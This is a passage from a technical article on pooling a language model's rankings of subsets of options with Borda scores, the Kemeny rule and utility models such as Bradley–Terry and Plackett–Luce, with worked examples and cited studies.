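Here x comes first in half of the rankings, and y and z in a quarter each, but every pair still splits 50–50. Relabelling the options gives a second mixture in which y comes first most often and a third in which z does. All three mixtures produce identical pairwise data, so any method that uses only those data can't distinguish them. For at least one mixture, it will correctly identify the option that most often comes first no more than a third of the time.

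In the first mixture, x also ranks last in half of the rankings. Pairwise data show only that x beats each rival half of the time, which would also be true of an option that always came second between two others that alternated between first and last place.

Larger subsets give more information, but still not enough. With four options and subsets of three, each option appears in three of the four possible subsets. Its position in the full ranking determines how often it comes first, second and third in them:

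| Position in the full ranking | Times first | Times second | Times third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

To isolate true first places, we could subtract half of the "times second" column from the "times first" column, which cancels the credit for position 2. This leaves position 3 at −1, so we add the "times third" column to bring it back to zero. But that gives position 4 a score of 3, the same as position 1. The result counts first and last places together, and no other combination of the columns separates them.

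For larger pools, Halpern and colleagues keep two options, a and b, next to each other and put a random selection of the others above them. They rank a ahead of b if that selection has an even number of members, and b ahead of a if it has an odd number. An empty selection counts as even, so a is sometimes first overall and b never is. Removing any single option hides this pattern. Without a or b, their order is no longer visible, and without one of the others, there is no way to tell whether the number above them was odd or even.

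The practical importance of this depends on the subset size. With 20 options and subsets of 19, two models that give the same answers can differ in how often an option comes first by at most one in 262,144, which nobody would care about. With subsets of five, the uncertainty is large. It follows from Halpern and colleagues' characterisation that these two patterns for an option's position in the full ranking look the same:

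- first in 46% of rankings, fifth in 43% and seventeenth in 11%
- second in 77% of rankings, eleventh in 19% and last in 4%

If the other 19 options are in random order around it, every subset of five produces the same mix of answers under both patterns. The option's Borda score is 0.82 in both cases, and it comes first in 61% of the subsets it appears in, but it is the overall favourite nearly half the time under one pattern and never under the other. This is an extreme example, but it means that researchers who use subset rankings should report which option has the highest Borda score and not call it the model's most frequent first choice. To find the most frequent first choice, they have to show the model the whole pool, which should be feasible for 20 short options.

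### Raw totals reward exposure

Two arithmetic mistakes can distort the Borda ordering even when the model's rankings are good. The simpler one is to add up points without dividing by how often each option appeared. Suppose one option appears 60 times in subsets of five and averages 2 points per appearance, while another appears 40 times and averages 2.8. The totals are 120 and 112, so the first option ranks higher. Dividing each total by the maximum possible, four points per appearance, gives scores of 0.5 and 0.7, which puts the second option ahead.

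Differences in exposure this large are common. With 200 random subsets of five from a pool of 20, the most frequently shown option typically appears about 23 more times than the least frequently shown one. For options near the middle of the ranking, this makes the variance of raw totals about two and a half times what it would be with equal exposure, so using raw totals for them loses about as much precision as discarding three of every five rankings.

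Following up on a close pair with 85 extra subsets, as in the earlier example, makes the problem worse. Those two options are each shown about 135 times, and every other option about 64 times. At 2 points per showing, each of the two collects 270 points, more than the 257 or so that another option would collect by winning every comparison.

Survey researchers routinely correct for how often each item appears. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, for example, adjusts each item's best-minus-worst count for its number of appearances. Raw totals don't need this correction when all items appear equally often, and in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), ordering 50 items by total wins in pairwise tournaments was nearly as accurate as two more elaborate methods.

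### Plain averages reward weak rivals

Dividing by exposure fixes the first mistake but leaves a second one, because an option's average also depends on which rivals it was ranked against. Suppose half of the pool is strong and half is weak. Option X beats 40% of strong rivals and 80% of weak ones, and option Y beats 50% and 90%. The full Borda scores are about 0.6 for X and 0.7 for Y. But if three-quarters of X's rivals in the sampled subsets were weak and three-quarters of Y's were strong, the plain averages would be 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y.

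Random drawing makes such a lopsided result unlikely and ensures that the errors average out over many studies, but they still matter within one study. Suppose a model has one fixed ordering of 20 options and never makes a mistake. After 200 random rankings of five, plain averages would still put two neighbouring options from the middle of the pool in the wrong order about one time in nine, purely because they were ranked against different options.

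If the sampling draws some rivals more often than others, more data won't remove the resulting bias. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that an option's wins divided by its comparisons converge to an average of its win rates against its rivals, weighted by how often the sampling draws each one. In the follow-up on a close pair, about 18% of each option's comparisons are against the other, which is only one of 19 rivals and should count for about 5%. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that many existing results on pooling assume uniform random sampling, so their guarantees may not hold under other designs.

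The formula used earlier to score A, B, C and D fixes this by averaging each option's win rates against all rivals with equal weight. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) credits this score to Ammar and Shah and shows that it is equivalent to the Borda count. With the errorless model, the scores are exactly right once every pair has appeared together, because each win rate is then correctly 0 or 1. With a real model and closely matched options, equal weighting adds some noise because some win rates are based on fewer answers than others, but in the running example this increases the variance by only a few per cent.

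### When some pairs never appear together

The repaired score needs a win rate for every pair, and random subsets may miss some. With 20 options in subsets of five, 50 rankings leave about 13 of the 190 pairs unseen on average. A hundred rankings leave about one, and 200 usually leave none.

A missing pair can matter even when all the other win rates are known exactly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of answers, B beats C in 60%, and A and C have never appeared together. B's Borda score is 0.5 whatever the missing win rate is. If A beats C half of the time, A has the highest score, at 0.55. If A beats C only 30% of the time, which is compatible with the other two win rates, C has the highest score.

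Halpern and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. With three options, a researcher who knows two of the three win rates exactly can't guarantee finding the Borda winner more than half of the time. For larger pools, a deterministic method must cover every pair to guarantee the right winner. With 20 options in subsets of five, that takes at least 19 different subsets, because each covers ten of the 190 pairs. In a pool of that size, though, missing one pair leaves only 1/19 of the score undetermined for each option in that pair. That is about 0.05, the gap between neighbouring options in a single full ranking.

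Transitivity is an unreliable way to fill the gap. If A ranks above B in one answer and B ranks above C in another, the two answers may come from different orderings, in which case neither supports counting A as beating C. Even when all the comparisons come from the same voter, the inferred results can be a biased sample. In an example from *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026), half of the voters prefer one of two options and half prefer the other. The direct and inferred comparisons always settle which option comes first for one half of the voters, but do so for the other half in only two of the six possible orders of presentation. The estimated win rates are therefore 25% and 75% even though the pair is tied, and randomising the order of presentation doesn't help.

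Entering 1/2 for the missing win rate is safer, and moves both scores towards the middle by at most about 0.026 each in a pool of 20. Another option is to leave the unseen rival out of the average, but this brings back a little of the weak-rival problem. The best option is to draw a few more subsets that contain the missing pairs, since the extra appearances don't bias an average of win rates.

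## How does the Kemeny rule handle rankings that cover only some options?

The rule skips any pair that an answer doesn't cover, so a ranking of five can count against an ordering on at most ten of the 190 pairs in a pool of 20. Write $n_{ij}$ for the number of answers that place option i above option j. The cost of an ordering σ is the number of placements it contradicts:

$$K(\sigma) = \sum_{i \text{ above } j \text{ in } \sigma} n_{ji}$$

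The Kemeny ordering is the one that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the model's rankings. Finding it requires only the number of times each option was ranked above each other option, so a researcher can work from a table of these counts, which has 380 entries for 20 options.

Whichever way an ordering arranges i and j, it contradicts at least the smaller of their two counts. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, uses this to split the cost into two parts:

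$$K(\sigma) = \sum_{\text{all pairs}} \min(n_{ij}, n_{ji}) \; + \sum_{\text{majorities that } \sigma \text{ reverses}} |n_{ij} - n_{ji}|$$

The first sum is the same for every ordering, so only the second affects the choice. Peters writes about full rankings, but the identity holds for each pair separately, so it applies to subset rankings too. If the majorities contain no cycle, a Kemeny ordering follows all of them. Otherwise, it reverses a set of majorities that breaks every cycle and has the smallest total margin of any such set.

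### Raw counts or win rates?

When every answer ranks the whole pool, every pair has the same exposure, and counts and win rates lead to the same ordering. With subsets they can lead to different ones. Suppose the answers about three options are:

| Majority | Answers | Margin in counts | Margin in win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 24–16 | 8 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| B over C | 7–3 | 4 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
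| C over A | 8–2 | 6 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

These majorities form a cycle, so any ranking must contradict at least one of them. In raw counts, B over C has the smallest margin. Reversing it gives C-A-B, which contradicts 25 placements, compared with 29 for B-C-A. In win rates, A over B has the smallest margin. Reversing it gives B-C-A, and the win rates this ranking contradicts add up to 1.1, compared with 1.3 for C-A-B.

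A follow-up on a close pair, like the one described earlier, would produce this kind of imbalance. If the researcher had stopped at ten answers about A and B, in the same proportions, the split would have been 6–4, and raw counts would also have given B-C-A. The 30 extra answers gave the weakest of the three preferences the largest margin in raw counts.

Win rates are the better choice for describing the model's long-run behavior. They estimate the ordering that the model would contradict least often if every pair came up equally often. With raw counts, the ordering being estimated depends on how the subsets were sampled, as it does with plain Borda averages.

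Raw counts make sense if every answer is evidence about one latent ordering, because 40 answers then provide more evidence than ten. Win rates ignore the number of answers, so they give a 3–0 split a larger margin than a 13–3 split. Yet a model with no preference between two options would produce a 3–0 or 0–3 split a quarter of the time, and a split at least as lopsided as 13–3 only about 2% of the time. In the running example of 200 rankings, how often two options appear together varies enough for a few pairs to differ this much.

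When the subsets are purely random, every pair is expected to appear equally often, so the two versions should mostly agree. After a follow-up on selected pairs, win rates are safer. The researcher can compute both versions from the same answers and, if they disagree, collect more answers about the pairs in the cycle that have few. In the example, 30 more answers each for B and C and for A and C would bring every pair to 40.

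Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, define the Kemeny cost for any table in which the two entries for each pair add up to 1, as win rates do. They don't require that a set of full rankings could have produced the table, and no set could have produced the one above. A full ranking can agree with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so across any set of full rankings those three win rates add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, although with only ten answers for two of the pairs, sampling error easily explains the excess.

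### Answers of different lengths

Raw counts also give longer rankings more weight, since a ranking of ten options contains 45 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of three contains only three. This matters only when a researcher pools rankings of different lengths, such as those from a pilot that used several subset sizes.

*A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield, 2018) gives an example with eleven judges and five options, here labelled A to E. Ten judges rank only two options each. Two of them put A over B, two put B over C, three put C over D, two put D over E, and one puts B over E. All ten are consistent with A-B-C-D-E. The eleventh judge ranks all five options in the reverse order. With raw counts, the Kemeny rule produces two tied orderings, E-C-D-A-B and C-D-E-A-B, both with A and B at the bottom.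 Only the eleventh judge compared A with C, D or E, and raw counts give those comparisons the same weight as any other judge's.

Erick Moreno-Centeno proposed a normalised distance that prevents this. It divides the number of contradicted placements in each answer by the number of placements the answer contains:

$$d(\sigma, r) = \frac{\text{pairs in } r \text{ that } \sigma \text{ places in the opposite order}}{k(k-1)/2}$$

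Every answer then adds between 0 and 1 to the total cost, whatever its length. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021) explain in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* that distances would otherwise tend to grow with the number of options a judge ranks. The calculation still needs only a pairwise table because, as Yoo and colleagues show, one can weight each placement by 1/(k(k − 1)) before adding it to the table. In the example, each placement by the eleventh judge then counts a tenth as much as a placement by any other judge, and A-B-C-D-E becomes the only Kemeny ordering.

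In a simulation, Yoo and colleagues pooled 50 rankings of subsets of 12 options. Most stayed close to one ordering and covered three to six options each, while a fifth stayed close to the reverse ordering and covered six to nine. The correlation between the pooled ordering and the majority's ordering fell to 0.65 with raw counts but stayed close to 1 with the normalised distance.

These results are about fairness between judges, which isn't a concern when all the answers come from one model. We care instead about how much information each answer gives. By the earlier estimate, a ranking of five nearly tied options gives about as much information as 5.4 independent pairwise answers. It counts as ten with raw counts and as one with the normalised distance, so normalising discards a lot of information. If a model's long rankings did reverse its short ones, as in the example, it would be better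 to pool each length separately, since the list length itself may be affecting the answers.

Normalising doesn't correct for some pairs appearing more often than others either. If all the answers about A, B and C in the previous example came from pairwise questions, minimising the normalised distance would give C-A-B, just as using raw counts does.

### Unseen pairs and tied orderings

If two options never appear together, their pair adds nothing to any ordering's total disagreement with the rankings. Entering a win rate of 1/2 for the pair leads to the same result, since it adds the same amount to every ordering's total. The positions of the two options then depend on the other pairs. Given "A over B" and "B over C", the rule returns A-B-C, even though A and C never appeared together.

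The Kemeny rule automatically makes this transitive inference, which was described as unreliable in the previous section. In the earlier example, where both majorities were 60%, A might beat C only 30% of the time. B-C-A and C-A-B would then tie for the least disagreement with the rankings, so A-B-C would not be a Kemeny ordering.

Election software often treats options missing from a ballot as tied for last place. With random subsets this would be a serious mistake, because the model never saw the missing options. When the model ranks five options from a pool of 20, its answer contains ten real pairwise comparisons. Treating the other 15 options as tied for last would add 75 invented ones, each placing a displayed option above one that wasn't displayed. The final ordering would then depend largely on how often each option happened to be drawn.

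Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno describe a case in which judges never compared most of the pairs. In a 2007 student paper competition, 63 judges each ranked three to five of 58 papers. They could have covered at most 630 of the 1,653 pairs, even if every judge had ranked five papers and no two had compared the same pair. The pooled ranking had seven levels, with up to 17 papers tied on one. Some ties may come from Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno's approximate method, but with so few comparisons, a full ordering of the 58 papers would have been largely arbitrary.

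Several orderings can also tie for the lowest total disagreement with the rankings, even when every pair has been seen. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, pool four full rankings of eight options, numbered 1 to 8, and find that eight orderings tie at the minimum of 35. These orderings agree on 24 of the 28 pairs and differ only on whether 1 comes before 7 and on where 3 stands relative to 2, 5 and 8. Option 3 can therefore be anywhere from first to fourth, which a program that prints only one Kemeny ordering would not show.

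Win rates and normalised distances produce fewer exact ties than raw counts. Yoo and colleagues favour normalising partly for this reason. In their simulations with 12 options and 100 subset rankings of varying lengths, the average number of tied orderings reached 42 with raw counts at some noise levels, but never exceeded two with the normalised distance. However, fractions with different denominators rarely add up to exactly the same total, so a unique winner may be ahead by a meaninglessly small amount. It is more informative to force two neighbouring options into the opposite order, solve again and see how much the total disagreement rises. Testing every neighbouring pair in a pool of 20 takes 19 extra runs.

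### Finding the best ordering

The pooled rankings can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from A to B whenever A beats B in a majority of the answers that include both. Each arrow is labeled with the margin. Finding a Kemeny ordering then means removing the set of arrows with the smallest total margin that leaves no cycles. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the pool, and most researchers believe that none exists.

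Researchers showed in 2001 that the problem is hard even with only four full rankings, and in July 2026 Peters and Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same for three. Peters credits the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra with finding the key construction. Madarasi also shows that even checking whether a proposed ordering is optimal is hard in the worst case.

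These proofs have little bearing on a pool of 20 options. The smallest case with any edges in Peters's construction has about 172 million options. Twenty options have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orderings, but dynamic programming avoids trying them all. For every group S of options, it finds the lowest cost f(S) of ordering that group, using the results for smaller groups:

$$f(S) = \min_{i \in S} \Big[ f(S \setminus \{i\}) + \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} n_{ij} \Big]$$

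Here i is the option ranked last within the group S, and the sum counts the answers that placed i above another member of S. A pool of 20 options has about a million groups, and the calculation takes roughly ten million steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. Each additional option doubles the number of groups, so the calculation would be impractical for 40 options.

Integer programming uses a variable $x_{ij}$ that equals 1 if i is above j and 0 otherwise. It minimises the sum of $n_{ji}x_{ij}$ under two kinds of constraint. For every pair, $x_{ij} + x_{ji} = 1$. For every three options, $x_{ij} + x_{jl} + x_{li} \le 2$, which rules out cycles. A pool of 20 options needs 190 yes-or-no decisions and 2,280 cycle constraints. A standard solver then finds an ordering and proves that no other has a smaller sum.

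*Advances at the Interface of Combinatorial Optimization and Computations Social Choice* (Akbari, 2022) lists the largest pools that exact methods had solved by 2022. The figure for 1,000 options comes from Phung and Hamel.

| Method | Pool size | Proves the ordering is best? |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound (discards groups of orderings that can't win) | 15 to 20 | yes |
| Integer programming | 40 in 2006, 210 by 2021 | yes |
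| Integer programming with many pairs settled in advance | about 1,000 | yes |
| Approximate Condorcet partitioning | thousands | no, but it limits the error |

The number of options only roughly indicates how hard it is to find an optimal ordering, because noisy answers make the problem harder. Yoo and colleagues used branch and bound to find every optimal ordering, including those with ties. With 16 options and very noisy rankings, some runs ran out of memory or were still unfinished after 24 hours.

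To settle pairs in advance, Phung and Hamel look for majorities that no Kemeny ordering could reverse. Suppose A beats B, but an ordering places B above A with other options between them. We could fix this by moving A up to just above B or B down to just below A, though either move may reverse other majorities. If A's margin over B is large enough that at least one of these moves must reduce the ordering's total disagreement with the rankings, every Kemeny ordering places A above B. In the example with eight options, this method settles all 24 pairs on which the eight tied orderings agree.

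The options may also split into groups such that every option in a higher group beats every option in a lower one. Each group can then be solved separately. Madarasi notes that if more than two-thirds of full rankings agree on the order of each pair, the majorities can't form a cycle, and they directly give the only Kemeny ordering. This guarantee doesn't hold for subset rankings, because different answers cover different pairs, and three pairs that each split 9–1 can still form a cycle.

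Local search is quicker than an exact method but can't prove that its result is best. The researcher starts from the Borda ordering, removes each option in turn, reinserts it where the ordering disagrees least with the model's rankings, and stops when no single move reduces the disagreement. A better ordering might require moving several options at once, so the search is worth repeating from a few random starting orders. For a pool of 20 options, though, an exact method takes so little computation that there is not much reason to stop at local search.

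*On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (2024) notes that sorting by Borda score gives an ordering whose total disagreement with the rankings is at most five times that of the Kemeny ordering, and Phung and Hamel give the same factor for tables of win rates. This guarantee is useless once the Kemeny ordering contradicts a fifth of the placements, because it then allows the Borda ordering to contradict all of them. Copeland's method, which sorts options by how many rivals they beat, has a weaker guarantee for win-rate tables, a factor of nine, but Phung and Hamel report that it usually gets closer in practice.

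### Young's likelihood argument and near-ties

Peyton Young's result that the Kemeny ordering is the most likely true ordering depends on a particular model of errors. Whenever a language model compares two options, it places them as its latent ordering does with probability p. This probability is above 1/2 and the same for every pair, and each comparison is independent of the others. If an ordering contradicts K of the M placements collected, the probability of the data under that ordering is

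$$p^{M-K}(1-p)^{K}$$

Each contradiction multiplies this probability by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1. The ordering with the fewest contradictions is therefore the most likely, and we can find it without knowing p. This supports using raw counts rather than win rates, because each placement contributes its own factor.

The placements within a subset ranking aren't independent. The Mallows model accounts for this by making the probability of a ranking proportional to $\phi^d$, where d is the number of misplaced pairs and $\phi = (1-p)/p$. The constant of proportionality depends on how many options are ranked, but not on the latent ordering. The ordering with the fewest contradictions is therefore still the most likely one, even when the subsets differ in size, as long as φ is the same for all of them. Permutation self-consistency, which pools a model's rankings of the same list shown in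 many shuffled orders, also uses the Kemeny rule.

Young's premise that every pair is equally easy to order is much harder to believe. Taken literally, it implies that a model asked about two options at a time would confuse its first choice with its last as often as it confuses two neighbours. Yoo and colleagues describe an alternative in which the model forms a noisy ranking of the whole pool and then reports only the options in the subset. With φ = 0.8 and 20 options, this model would put neighbours in the right order 56% of the time, and the first and last options 96% of the time. Under Young's premise, both figures would be 56% when the model is asked about two options at a time.

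Subset rankings can be used to test this premise. The test counts only pairs with no other displayed option between them in the final ordering. If the premise is right, the answers should follow that ordering about as often for neighbours in the pool as for options ten places apart. They will probably follow it much less often for neighbours, because a model that barely prefers one joke to another will often reverse them.

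When the majorities contain no cycle, the Kemeny ordering agrees with all of them. It is then the most likely ordering even if accuracy varies between pairs, as long as accuracy never falls below 1/2. The assumption of equal accuracy starts to matter when the majorities form a cycle, and near-ties are a common cause of cycles. If a model is indifferent between three options and each pair has an odd number of independent answers, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time.

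In the example with A, B and C, the result depends heavily on whether all three pairs share one accuracy. If they do, and we fit that accuracy separately to each ordering, C-A-B is about 2.2 times as likely as B-C-A. If each pair can have its own accuracy of at least 1/2, B-C-A is about 2% more likely than C-A-B. We can then treat the 24–16 split on A and B as a weak preference measured many times, which it probably is, and the data hardly favour either ordering.

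## When do Borda, Kemeny and fitted utility scores disagree?

Borda, Kemeny and fitted utility scores can disagree with as few as three options, even when we know the win rates exactly. Suppose a model answers A-B-C 60% of the time and B-C-A the other 40%. Then A beats both B and C in 60% of answers, and B always beats C.

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
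| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Borda gives B-A-C. The Kemeny ordering is A-B-C, because the win rates it contradicts add up to 0.8, compared with 1.0 for B-A-C.

The Kemeny rule puts A first because A beats both of its rivals. When the majorities contain no cycle, only the direction of each contest matters, so B's win rate over C could fall from 1.0 to 0.51 without changing the result. The Borda score also counts the size of each victory, so it puts B first, because B loses only narrowly to A and always beats C. If B beat C only 80% of the time, A and B would tie, and below 80% A would come first. Borda's order for A and B therefore depends on how B does against C, and removing C from the pool would put A ahead.

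The Kemeny rule partly protects against this. *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking* (Ali and Meila, 2011) describes it as the only rule that satisfies both the independence of irrelevant alternatives and reinforcement (if two sets of answers separately give the same ordering, pooling them gives it too). But this independence holds only in a weak form. Removing the first or last option from a Kemeny ordering leaves the others in the same order, but removing one from the middle can rearrange them if the majorities form a cycle.

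Which ordering is better depends on its use. B beats a randomly chosen rival 70% of the time and A only 60%, so B is the better pick if we want an option that usually comes out ahead. The Kemeny ordering is better for predicting which of two randomly chosen options the model will place higher. It would be right 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the Borda ordering. In a related setting, Lu and Boutilier (2010) show that under certain conditions the Kemeny ordering is the best one to choose from when some candidates may be unavailable.

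There are limits to how far the two rules can diverge. An option that beats every rival has a Borda score above 1/2, and the scores average exactly 1/2, so Borda can't put that option last. For the same reason, it can't put an option that loses to every rival first. It can still rank such an option surprisingly high. Hosseini and colleagues use an example with 100 voters:

- 44 rank A over B over C over D
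- 24 rank B over C over D over A
- 18 rank C over D over B over A
- 14 rank D over C over B over A

A loses 56–44 to every other option, so Kemeny ranks it last (B-C-D-A). Borda ranks it third (B-C-A-D), because D loses heavily to B and C. Ordering the options by their worst head-to-head result puts A second (B-A-C-D).

### What utility models assume

In the general form of utility model that Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe, the chance that option i beats option j depends only on the difference between their scores:

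$$p_{ij} = F(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Here F is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function, $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the Thurstone model uses the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone proposed that an option's appeal varies between occasions according to a normal distribution, and that the chooser picks whichever option appeals more at the time. *Utility Engineering* fits a model of this type to language models' choices.

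Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models usually make similar predictions. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time and Thurstone predicts 85.3%. The relative difference is larger for rare upsets. If both win rates are 90%, Bradley–Terry predicts that C beats A in 1.2% of answers, while Thurstone predicts 0.5%.

For longer rankings, the Plackett–Luce model fills the places from the top. Suppose A, B and C have strengths ($e^{\theta}$) of 4, 2 and 1. A takes first place with probability 4/7, and B then takes second with probability 2/3, so the ranking A-B-C has probability 8/21, or about 38%.

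Adding an option D with a strength of 3 lowers A's chance of coming first from 4/7 to 4/10, and B's from 2/7 to 2/10. A still comes first twice as often as B, and it ranks above B in two-thirds of answers, whatever else is in the subset. Plackett–Luce assumes that a new option takes first places from the existing ones in proportion to their strengths. If D closely resembled A, it might take a larger share of A's first places than of B's, and the assumption would be wrong.

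Plackett–Luce models a ranking as a series of choices from the top down, so it can produce odd results when its assumptions fail. In the earlier example, where half of the answers are x-y-z and half are z-y-x, Borda and a Bradley–Terry fit to the pairs both tie all three options. But the best Plackett–Luce fit to the whole rankings gives y about 1.41 times the strength of each of the others. It ranks y first, even though y never comes first in the answers, because y is always chosen second over the one remaining option.

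A researcher can instead split the rankings into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry, which loses little precision if the Plackett–Luce model holds, as Hajek and colleagues showed. But the split should include every pair. Khetan (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warns that naive splitting can give inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however much data we collect. For example, if A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A should beat C 80% of the time. If we keep only the pairs that are next to each other in each ranking, that falls to 73%, because the rankings determine which comparisons we keep, and we lose those in which A is far ahead of C. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, study this kind of incompleteness, in which we see only a random set of positions from the full ranking. Drawing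 subsets of options at random before the model ranks them avoids the problem.

### When the three approaches must agree

In any of these pairwise models, an option with a higher score does better against every third option than one with a lower score, and it wins most direct comparisons between the two. Borda ranks it higher because its average win rate is higher, and Kemeny does so because the majority prefers it, so both methods give the order of the scores. Shah and Wainwright note that the same holds without scores if the options can be ordered so that a higher one does at least as well as a lower one against every rival, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity.

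The opening example breaks this condition. A beats B, but B does better than A against C, so no set of scores can reproduce the win rates. If Borda and Kemeny disagree and exact ties aren't the cause, either the win rates contain sampling error or the model's preferences don't fit a single scale of this kind.

A Bradley–Terry fit still returns an ordering when the condition fails. With equal exposure for every pair, the example gives scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C:

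| Contest | Actual win rate | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. When all pairs appear equally often, an option with more wins therefore gets a higher score, so the fit gives the same order as Borda. In this example, a Plackett–Luce fit to the whole rankings also gives B-A-C.

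The Bradley–Terry ranking can change when some pairs appear more often than others, even if every win rate stays the same. It puts A first if A and B appear together more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Collecting extra answers about a close pair can therefore reverse the pair's order in a fitted model. If the utility model were correct, extra answers would only make the scores more precise.

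### What the guarantees cover

Shah and Wainwright prove that sorting options by their number of wins recovers the order of their average win rates, given enough independent pairwise comparisons and large enough gaps between neighbouring options. They call this Copeland counting, but it uses the Borda score, whereas Copeland's method counts the rivals an option beats more often than not. The proof doesn't depend on how the win rates arise, so it holds even when preferences form cycles or fit no utility model.

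They also show that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Knowing that the model is correct therefore gives only a limited advantage in sorting the options. But the constant is large, since the gap at which counting is guaranteed to work is 56 times the gap below which every method can fail. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so another method could in principle need about 3,000 times fewer.

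In these proofs, the right order is the order of average win rates, which is B-A-C in the opening example. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) instead looks for the ordering that contradicts the long-run pairwise probabilities least, which is the Kemeny target. It proves that each method converges under a different condition:

| Method | Condition for finding the right order |
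|---|---|
| Rank centrality (similar to PageRank) and least squares | Bradley–Terry holds |
| Borda and maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry | "low noise", which is more general |
| A method built on support vector machines | "generalised low noise", which is more general still |

A Bradley–Terry fit can therefore find the right order even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. For Borda to find the Kemeny order, the winner of each contest must also have the higher average win rate. A minimum margin in every contest, which is how Shah and Wainwright summarise low noise, is not enough. In the opening example, the winner of every contest has a win rate of at least 60%, but Borda still reverses A and B.

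Estimating the sizes of the scores accurately requires more than getting their order right. *Rank Centrality* (2012) gives near-optimal error bounds for the scores, but only for data that follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the data don't follow it, the scores may still be useful for sorting, but the win rates they imply can be misleading, as with the 42% for A over B.

Borda's efficiency also depends on which comparisons help distinguish the options. Suppose there are 20 options, each pair is compared 11 times independently, and the better option has a 60% chance of winning each comparison. Two neighbouring options then have the same expected results against the other 18, and only their direct comparisons distinguish them. Borda scores put them in the right order about 58% of the time, while the majority in their direct comparisons is right about 75% of the time. Under a utility model, comparisons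 with the other 18 options also favour the better option, and Borda does better than the direct majority. The utility model seems more plausible for real preferences, because a language model that slightly prefers one joke to another will probably also prefer it slightly more often to the other jokes in the pool.

Noise can also make Kemeny behave more like Borda. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah consider voters who are unsure of their own rankings, and look for the ordering with the fewest expected disagreements. They show that finding it requires only the probability that each voter prefers one item to another, for every pair of items. When the voters are very uncertain, the best ordering depends partly on the Borda counts of the rankings at the centre of their uncertainty, and may differ from the Kemeny ordering of those rankings.

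This can happen in the opening example. Suppose the model still follows A-B-C 60% of the time and B-C-A 40% of the time, but noise reverses each pair of neighbours in a third of answers and the first and last options in about a quarter. A's win rate over B falls from 60% to just under 50%, because noise reverses A and B more often in A-B-C, where they are neighbours, than in B-C-A, where they are at opposite ends. With enough answers, the Kemeny rule would then return B-A-C, just like Borda.

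### Experiments on simulated and human rankings

Ali and Meila ran 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on 49 sets of rankings. Web searches supplied 37 of the sets, with four search engines ranking about 315 results per query. One set came from 16 runs of women's giant slalom with 59 skiers, and the other 11 were simulated. On every set, Borda's ordering contradicted at most 2.5% more placements than the minimum. In a Plackett–Luce simulation with 50 options and 100 rankings, it contradicted about 0.3% more than the minimum.

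These percentages make the two rules look more alike than they are. With 100 completely random rankings, following every majority would still contradict about 46% of placements, while an arbitrary ordering contradicts about 50%. Even an ordering chosen without looking at the data would therefore contradict at most about 9% more placements than the best one. In the opening example, Borda differs from Kemeny on only one pair but contradicts 25% more placements. General guarantees don't settle how close the rules are either, because *How to aggregate Top-lists* (2018) notes that copying one of the input rankings at random also stays within a constant factor of the minimum total disagreement with the inputs.

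The ordering with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings isn't necessarily the correct one. In all of Ali and Meila's simulated examples, a different ordering was used to generate the data. They recommend Borda when the rankings largely agree, because more complicated methods then add little. When there is almost no agreement, they find that adding a single ranking can change the Kemeny ordering so much that it has no real meaning.

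All of Ali and Meila's algorithms worked with full rankings, so they had to complete some rankings themselves. They added results missing from a search engine's top 100 below it in random order, and placed skiers who missed a race below those who took part. A model's subset rankings should not be filled in this way, so the 2.5% figure may not apply to them.

De Weerdt, Gerding and Stein (2016), in *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error*, tested rankings with missing options. They looked for the ordering with the smallest expected distance from the true one, which can differ from the most likely ordering. Suppose the true ordering is A-B-C with probability 40%, B-A-C with probability 30% and B-C-A with probability 30%. A-B-C is the most likely ordering, but it would put 0.9 pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 0.7 for B-A-C.

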